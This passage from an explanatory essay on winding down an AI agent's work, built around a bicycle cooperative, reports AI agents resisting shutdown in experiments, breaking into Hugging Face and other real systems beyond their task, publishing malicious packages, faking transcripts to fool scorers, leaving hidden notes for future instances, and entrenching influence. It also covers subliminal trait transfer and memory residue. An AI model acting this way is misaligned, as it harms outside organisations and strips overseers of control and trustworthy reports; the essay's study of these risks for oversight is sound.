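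The staff should also be free to stop doing things the agent's way. If they can explain why they follow a procedure and would change it for a good reason, the knowledge is theirs. If their only reason is that the agent told them to, the cooperative should review the procedure with them, even if it has worked well so far. Effect 3 should therefore stay, with corrections, and most of the work is writing down the reasons for each procedure while the agent can still supply them.

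### Data that looks harmless

Suppose the cooperative now wants a cheaper successor and trains a small model on a year of the agent's emails. Someone reads the emails first and removes anything objectionable. This may not be enough, because a model can pick up traits from data even when nobody can see those traits in it.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the design in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then produces unrelated material, such as number sequences, and a filter removes any reference to the trait. Researchers train a "student" that starts from the same base model on what is left, and a control student on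 numbers from a teacher without the trait. They then ask both students neutral questions. Cloud and colleagues found that students could pick up animal preferences, and even a tendency to misbehave, from numbers, code or written reasoning.

In the replication, one student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, against about 0.06% for the control student. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance, so looking at the numbers would not have revealed much. But the effect varied a great deal. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely than the control to name those animals, and the model Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

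Cloud and colleagues concluded that traits transfer through numbers only when the teacher and student share a base model, and later work has found only weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student built on the same model can predict those numbers better by shifting in the same direction, and that shift also makes it like owls. In a different model, much of the shift does not have the same effect, so learning it improves the student's predictions less.

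The training method matters as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), although they did find that the method made a large difference. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student model named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest such addition, and 3% of the time when the researchers retrained the whole model. But other ways of restraining the training also strengthened the effect, as did more data. A small business would probably choose low-rank adaptation because it is cheaper, and a busy agent may leave a lot of data.

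Useful skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training a student on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions raised its accuracy at counting letters by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student with a different base model gained nothing from such answers. So if the cooperative chooses a different base model, it may lose some of the benefits of training on the agent's output.

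These experiments gave the teacher a trait on purpose, and nothing suggests that a typical booking agent has a strange one. The concern is about training other models on the agent's emails; the experiments don't show that people pick up hidden traits by reading them. If the cooperative wants only the facts, it could train the successor on booking records and text written by staff. If it also wants the agent's skill, it could train the successor on the agent's emails and, as in the experiments, train a control on similar emails from another source. It could then ask both models which supplier they would recommend, or whether the old agent should return. If their answers differed greatly, that would be a reason to reject the successor, even if nobody could find anything wrong with the emails. Similar answers would be only mild reassurance, because nobody can ask about every possible trait.

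### What remains after deletion

The agent's own memory is easier to delete than a trait in a successor, but deleting the original entries may leave a good deal behind. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for removing information from AI systems and distinguishes three kinds of residue in agents. Content residue is still readable. Behavioural residue still affects what the agent decides. Derivational residue lets somebody reconstruct the deleted content from summaries, skills or other things the agent made from it.

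Suppose a customer asks the cooperative to delete her address. Deleting the address entry would not remove three kinds of residue. An old copy of the address in a message log is content residue. If the agent still schedules the collection van for her street every Thursday, that is behavioural residue. A note about "the customer above the bakery by the station" is derivational residue, because anyone who knows the town can work out where she lives.

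Xu and colleagues report a test of the problem in which researchers planted invented secrets in 50 chat histories, deleted them in different ways and then tried to extract them. The scores show how much they could still extract word for word from the worse of two layers of memory:

| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the original entries only | 0.20 | 0.22 |
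| Also rewrote the summaries | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Purged everything derived from them | 0 | 0 |

The test covered invented secrets and a few kinds of question, and did not measure whether later updates could bring the secrets back. Still, it suggests that the technician should look for summaries and backups before telling the customer that her address is gone.

Deleting information from an agent's memory does not remove it from the model either. In another experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, researchers removed medical questions from a system's memory and also adjusted the model. The memory returned none of the deleted items, but the model still answered 73% of those questions correctly. Many of the correct answers may have come from other sources, which makes it harder to tell whether the deletion worked. The ideal comparison is with a model retrained without the data, but retraining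 is often too expensive. The cooperative may be able to afford it for a small successor if it has kept a list of what it used for training.

Before it deletes the agent's memory, the cooperative should also move any useful lessons into documents that people can check. Otherwise it could lose the reason for the Monday rule.

### Handover notes and hidden messages

A retiring agent will often have good advice for its successor. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes a mathematics project whose organisers required AI agents to record every dead end. The agents logged approaches that turned out to be false or circular, along with the counterexamples, and later agents used the log to narrow their search. The accompanying book includes some of these entries. The cooperative's agent could leave a similar list of suppliers that delivered late and reminder emails that customers ignored.

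An agent can also pass its successor a message that is hidden from the people in charge. Humans have already written hidden messages for AI systems. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research papers, found an instruction telling any AI reviewer to be favourable. It was in a figure in a preprint, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher later retracted the published paper.

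At least one model has reportedly tried something similar. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which an early version of the model left hidden notes for future instances of itself in order to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought the attempts would probably not have worked in practice, and Anthropic released a later version of the model.

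An open note may influence a successor just as much as a hidden one, since the agent writes it for that purpose. But the cooperative knows the open note exists, can read it and can decide not to pass it on. If the agent writes that the present supplier is the only reliable one, the technician can check this against the delivery records and delete the sentence if it is wrong, which would be impossible if the note were hidden.

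The cooperative should have the agent put all its notes in one file, in plain language and with its reasons. The technician should copy only the visible text into a new file and give the successor that copy as information, not instructions. She should also search places a successor would read but people rarely do, such as code comments and the descriptions of scheduled jobs. If she finds a message there that the agent did not disclose, she should show it to the board before anyone starts the successor.

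## How do the tests combine, and do they leave room for long-term work?

The tests of purpose, reversibility, independence and consent sometimes conflict, so a technician sorting a year of an agent's effects needs to know which to apply first. No regulator seems to have published an order for them. The order below is a proposal that nobody has tried in practice.

1. Was the effect within the mandate? If not, the cooperative should remove it, unless the board knowingly adopts it or outsiders have relied on it in good faith.
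2. Is it a result of the task or a leftover means? Leftover means should go as soon as no result needs them.
3. Does anything still act for the agent, or need the agent in order to work? The cooperative should stop whatever acts for the agent, and find another way to run whatever needs it.
4. Can the principal change the effect later at a reasonable cost? If not, the board should look for a way out now, while the agent can still explain what it did.
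5. Did the principal know what it was agreeing to? If not, the board should decide again with the facts in front of it.
6. Whom would it hurt to undo the effect? The answer decides how much notice, time or compensation those people get.

The questions about the mandate, leftovers and the agent's continuing role come early because the technician can answer them mostly from records, which settles the simple cases without taking up the board's time. The question about harm to other people comes last because the answer usually changes how and when the cooperative removes something, and only occasionally whether it does. But somebody has to ask it before deleting anything.

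There are four possible outcomes. The cooperative can keep an effect as it is. It can keep the effect after a handover, in which someone takes it over from the agent. It can phase the effect out, with a fixed end date and a named person in charge. Or it can remove the effect at once, meaning by the end of the agent's last day.

The verdicts for the eight effects on the cooperative's list might look like this, assuming that the nightly job sends customers their reminders and that the cooperative can leave the supplier contract on three months' notice.

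| Effect | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Booking software | Keep | The cooperative ordered it and already holds the code |
| 2. Customers, 240 with open repairs | Keep after handover | The shops owe them the repairs that the agent promised |
| 3. Manual and trained staff | Keep after handover | Staff need the reasons behind the instructions |
| 4. Supplier contract | Keep | The board can leave it later if it finds a better one |
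| 5. Pricing model | Phase out | Only the agent can retrain it |
| 6. Nightly job | Keep after handover | Customers need the reminders, but the job runs under the agent's credentials |
| 7. Copy on an outside server | Remove at once | It can act without anyone at the cooperative starting it |
| 8. By-law | Remove at once | Nobody should need a retired agent's approval |

Some of these verdicts would change if the facts were different. If leaving the supplier contract cost half the remaining payments, the verdict would become "phase out", and the cooperative would keep buying from the supplier while trying to negotiate a shorter term. The by-law can end on the last day only if the members vote beforehand, so somebody has to put it on an agenda weeks earlier.

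### When the tests disagree

The pricing model is the hardest of the eight. It is a result the cooperative asked for, but without the agent, the extra money it earns the shops falls from €100,000 a year to €30,000. A contractor's simpler model would cost €10,000 and earn them €75,000 a year. Suppose the contractor needs two months to build it, and the shops earn nothing extra while they have no model.

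| What the cooperative does | First year after the agent leaves | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agent's model | €30,000 | €30,000 at most |
| Removes it at once and has the simpler one built | €52,500 | €75,000 |
| Uses it for two months while the contractor works | €57,500 | €75,000 |

Phasing out the model is the best of these options, probably by more than the table shows, because the model's prices will still be fairly accurate for the first two months. Somebody on the board will point out that it is still much worse than €100,000.

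A wind-down duty does not forbid the board from renewing the agent's mandate for pricing alone. The board should renew it by a vote, with a new term and new limits, preferably once the simpler model exists and the board has a real choice. In general, the more valuable an effect is, the more effort the cooperative should put into replacing it. But that value should not determine whether the agent keeps its position, because then any agent could stay by making something valuable that only it can run.

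Authority and reliance can also conflict. Suppose the agent exceeded its mandate by promising 30 customers a free second repair, and the customers could not have known this. The cooperative should honour those promises and make no more, so the effect ends gradually.

The board might also want to keep something that the tests would remove. If it decides, knowing the facts, to keep the copy on the outside server as an emergency replacement, the copy needs its own mandate, with an owner, limits and an end date. The board should not leave the copy running because nobody objected.

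### Two incidents from 2026

Companies have already had to clear up after agents that went far beyond their task. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had found each other on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

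OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that on 20 July its staff shut down six workloads that the models had created in its systems, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also began to rebuild the affected cluster, its database and its storage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company removed the attackers' foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, so those could stay.

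The other incident involved a single model. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three cases in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security system removed it. The model had also opened an email account and a registry account, and had obtained credentials from a security company whose scanner ran the package. Removing the package did not revoke those credentials, which would work until the company changed them.

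These leftovers are easy to classify. Nobody at OpenAI had to weigh the benefits of 22 unauthorised administrator accounts, and nobody could have relied on them in good faith. The package had to be removed whether or not the instructions allowed it, because Anthropic had no right to authorise an attack on a stranger's computers. It looks slightly harder to classify because Anthropic had told the model to find a hidden piece of information and had put no limits on where it could look, so one could argue that publishing the package was within the mandate.

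OpenAI preserved evidence during the cleanup and moved the weights of the main model involved (the numbers that make up the model) into restricted storage. It also reported the software flaws its agents had found to the company that makes the software, so some useful knowledge survived with people who could fix the flaws. Other effects will stay because nobody can remove them. For example, the agents had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and new passwords do not undo that.

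It was much harder to find the leftovers and clear them in the right order. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this cleared the message board only as a side effect, because the responders did not yet understand what the board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

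A principal should therefore stop an agent before clearing up after it, and finish clearing up before starting a successor. The cooperative's next agent will probably have no bad intentions, but if it finds its predecessor's credentials while trying to fix a booking, and they still work, it may well use them.

Authorised work is harder to classify because somebody wanted each part of it. The cooperative's agent signed the supplier contract within its spending limit, and it built the pricing model because the cooperative had asked for better prices. A technician can't classify either one by checking a list of permissions, so it matters who makes the judgement.

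### Who judges what the agent leaves?

The cooperative might let the agent sort its own effects, since the agent usually knows most about them. An agent that wanted to keep its influence could then describe the pricing model as essential and the by-law as a safeguard, and both descriptions would be partly true.

An agent can also misjudge its effects without wanting anything for itself. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 considered early on whether it was on the real internet, and recognised that publishing the package there would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and never reconsidered. A booking agent that wrongly concluded in March that the board approved of outside backups might sincerely list the copy as authorised.

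The agent's own records are not a safe substitute for its judgement. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined were false in places, because agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The trials were small, and METR may have missed other cases. Where the agents gave a reason, it was to fool an automated scorer, not people. A principal might well score its agent on how tidy the handover is, which would give the agent a similar reason to make the inventory look better instead of tidying up.

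Copies can hide how much depends on an agent. Arbital describes two AIs that share a task, each of which would take over if the other did nothing. Each can correctly conclude that it makes almost no difference, because the other would have done the work, even though together they make a very large difference. Similarly, the cooperative's agent could report that nothing depends on it because the outside copy can retrain the pricing model, and the copy could report the same of itself because the agent can. The board should therefore ask what depends on the agent and all its copies together.

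These problems are easier to manage if the cooperative keeps an inventory from the first day. Whenever the agent makes something that could outlast its mandate, it should add an entry recording the purpose, who approved it, what depends on it and how to end it. The entry for the supplier contract would take five minutes to write on the day of signing. Without it, somebody nine months later would have to work out the reason for the three-year term from old emails, or ask the agent, which by then may have an interest in the answer. The agent should be able to add entries but not change old ones, and the technician should check the entries against outside records once a month.

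The board should also have an outsider review the inventory before the last day. The reviewer could be a contractor or an agent from another provider, as long as they report to the board. METR's investigation shows that such a review can be useful but narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with over a thousand transcripts to examine, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems that METR calls often unreliable. OpenAI's clean-up was outside their scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although METR says this hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The cooperative's reviewer needs a brief that covers what will remain after the agent leaves, as well as what it did.

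The cooperative cannot count on the people affected to report problems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations when it published its findings, and neither had noticed that a model had broken in. A supplier or customer is even less likely to notice that the agent has kept a way to change an order.

The final check must come after the agent's access ends, because some effects only appear then. METR describes agents that set up triggers to send information back after they had stopped running. Checks also need repeating. OpenAI had reported all workloads involving the affected family of models shut down by 23 July, but found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. At the cooperative, watching the booking database for a month would catch the nightly job but miss one that runs every quarter, so the technician should check again after the next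 quarter ends.

The technician can remove plainly unauthorised leftovers without waiting for a meeting, after saving whatever an investigation might need. The board should decide about the rest. The agent may explain and recommend, but the board should treat its recommendation, and the technician's, as evidence from an interested party, since the technician might gain much influence if everything passes to her. At least one person besides the technician should be able to run each important result.

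### Would the duty deter useful long-term work?

An agent that has to give up its position after twelve months might avoid work that takes longer. For example, it might offer discounts that raise this year's bookings instead of setting up a three-year apprenticeship scheme for mechanics. A principal might also avoid long-term work if it expected to lose what it had paid for.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection to a method for training agents not to resist being switched off, in which the agent is meant to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In Thorstad's example, an agent collecting coins on a grid has two steps, or five if it first presses a button, and can collect more coins in the longer run. An ordinary agent tends to press the button, while the neutral agent picks a length at random. If the short run offered 1 coin and the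 long run 100, the neutral agent would collect 50.5 on average, about half of what it could have had. The researchers who developed the method acknowledge this problem. Thorstad calls such a loss of performance a safety tax, and thinks people should be surer that agents will resist shutdown before accepting it.

A wind-down duty does not require this much indifference. The agent should care how its work does after it has gone, without trying to extend its own stay. An agent indifferent to everything after its last day would have no reason to prefer the simpler pricing model. It is hard to train an agent to care about its work without also wanting to stay, since an agent rewarded for lasting results may resist retirement if it expects them to fail without it. It is easier to write the distinction into a mandate and have a person judge the results after the handover.

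The duty also removes less than the objection assumes. Of the eight effects in the cooperative's table, five stay in some form, including nearly everything customers and mechanics use. If the shops know this from the start, they have more reason to learn the new booking system, because they can expect to still have it next year. Uncertainty about what will survive probably deters long-term work more than a predictable duty does.

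A better objection is that an inventory, rehearsals and an outside review all take time from the work itself, and the cooperative could save most of that time by leaving every decision to the end. Suppose a year's work would leave 100 effects, of which 80 are useful and 20 entrench the agent. On average, the cooperative loses €2,000 for each useful effect it removes by mistake and €5,000 for each entrenching effect it leaves in place. These figures and the error rates in the table are invented.

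| Approach | Useful effects removed | Entrenching effects left | Cost of mistakes | Cost of planning and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 20 | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| Remove everything | 80 | 0 | €160,000 | €0 | €160,000 |
| Decide everything at the end | 8 | 8 | €56,000 | €5,000 | €61,000 |
| Plan for handover from the start | 4 | 2 | €18,000 | €25,000 | €43,000 |

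Planning leaves fewer entrenching effects partly because reviewers find more of them and partly because the agent creates fewer. If the agent has to write down in the third month who can approve software changes after it leaves, somebody will probably notice the problem with the by-law before the members vote.

On these figures, planning from the start saves €18,000 compared with deciding at the end, and would still be worthwhile at any cost up to €43,000. For a job a tenth of the size, it would prevent only €3,800 of mistakes, which would not pay for many rehearsals. An agent that spends a month sorting files should therefore have a much lighter duty than one that runs a booking service for a year.

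The estimate leaves out individual large choices, which could reverse the result. For example, choosing the simpler pricing model from the start would have cost the cooperative €20,000 during the mandate, more than the €18,000 that planning saves. The cooperative gets that money back only if the agent leaves, and it gains more the sooner that happens. A principal that intends to renew its agent for many years might reasonably choose the complicated model, although the agent's provider could still raise the price or withdraw the agent.

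Some work needs the same agent for several years, for which the principal can grant a longer mandate or renew a short one. The apprenticeship scheme could run under three one-year mandates. At each renewal, the board would look at the inventory and have a person run the scheme for a week. This would interrupt the agent's work a little, but the board could renew because the scheme was going well rather than because nobody else knew how to run it.

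The duty will still rule out some good projects. An agent should not start a project whose result is worth having only while that particular agent runs it, unless the principal is willing to keep renewing the mandate. The loss is probably small for a business like the cooperative. It could be larger in research, where an agent might be the only one able to follow its own approach. Nobody seems to have measured this loss.

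### Stopping comes before tidying

Even a well-planned wind-down may be unfinished when the principal has to stop the agent. Unfinished work alone seems to lead some models to keep working. Thorstad summarises an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

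When a prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested three leading models and eliminated the behaviour by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the experiment provides little evidence that models would resist shutdown when the request and its reasons are clear, let alone in a catastrophe. Newer models have since replaced those in the experiment.

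The result is still a useful warning for wind-downs, because tidying is also a task. An agent that has to return deposits, write notes and delete test jobs may treat a stop as an interruption. Its mandate should say plainly that a stop takes priority over every wind-down duty, and the principal still needs a kill switch in case the agent ignores that instruction.

People can make the same mistake as the models. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that stopping the test was not required. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this was one of several warning signs OpenAI missed or did not act on. The staff did not have all the information that investigators later gathered.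 But letting a dangerous test continue can do far more harm than stopping a test unnecessarily, which usually wastes some time and computing.

An agent that has done damage should not stay on to repair it either. In another of the incidents Anthropic describes, a research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was real, and ended its attack. Going back in to clean up would have meant making more unauthorised changes to the company's system, and could have destroyed evidence of what had happened. The model was right to stop, and it was up to Anthropic and the company to repair the damage.

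Some agents cannot safely stop in the middle of an action. A self-driving car, for example, has to pull over first. That last manoeuvre is part of stopping, so the car's designers should build it in beforehand, keep it short and make it work even if the rest of the system has failed. Work that isn't needed for a safe stop, such as writing a better manual, does not count as part of stopping.

If the inventory is up to date, an early stop is usually manageable. Suppose the board stops the cooperative's agent on a Tuesday in the eleventh month because it has found payments that nobody can explain, and 240 customers have repairs open. The technician revokes the agent's credentials, saves the logs and prints the list of repairs with their prices and promised dates. Calling every customer takes 20 hours at five minutes a call, so four employees can finish by Wednesday morning, starting with customers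 who expect to collect a bicycle that day.
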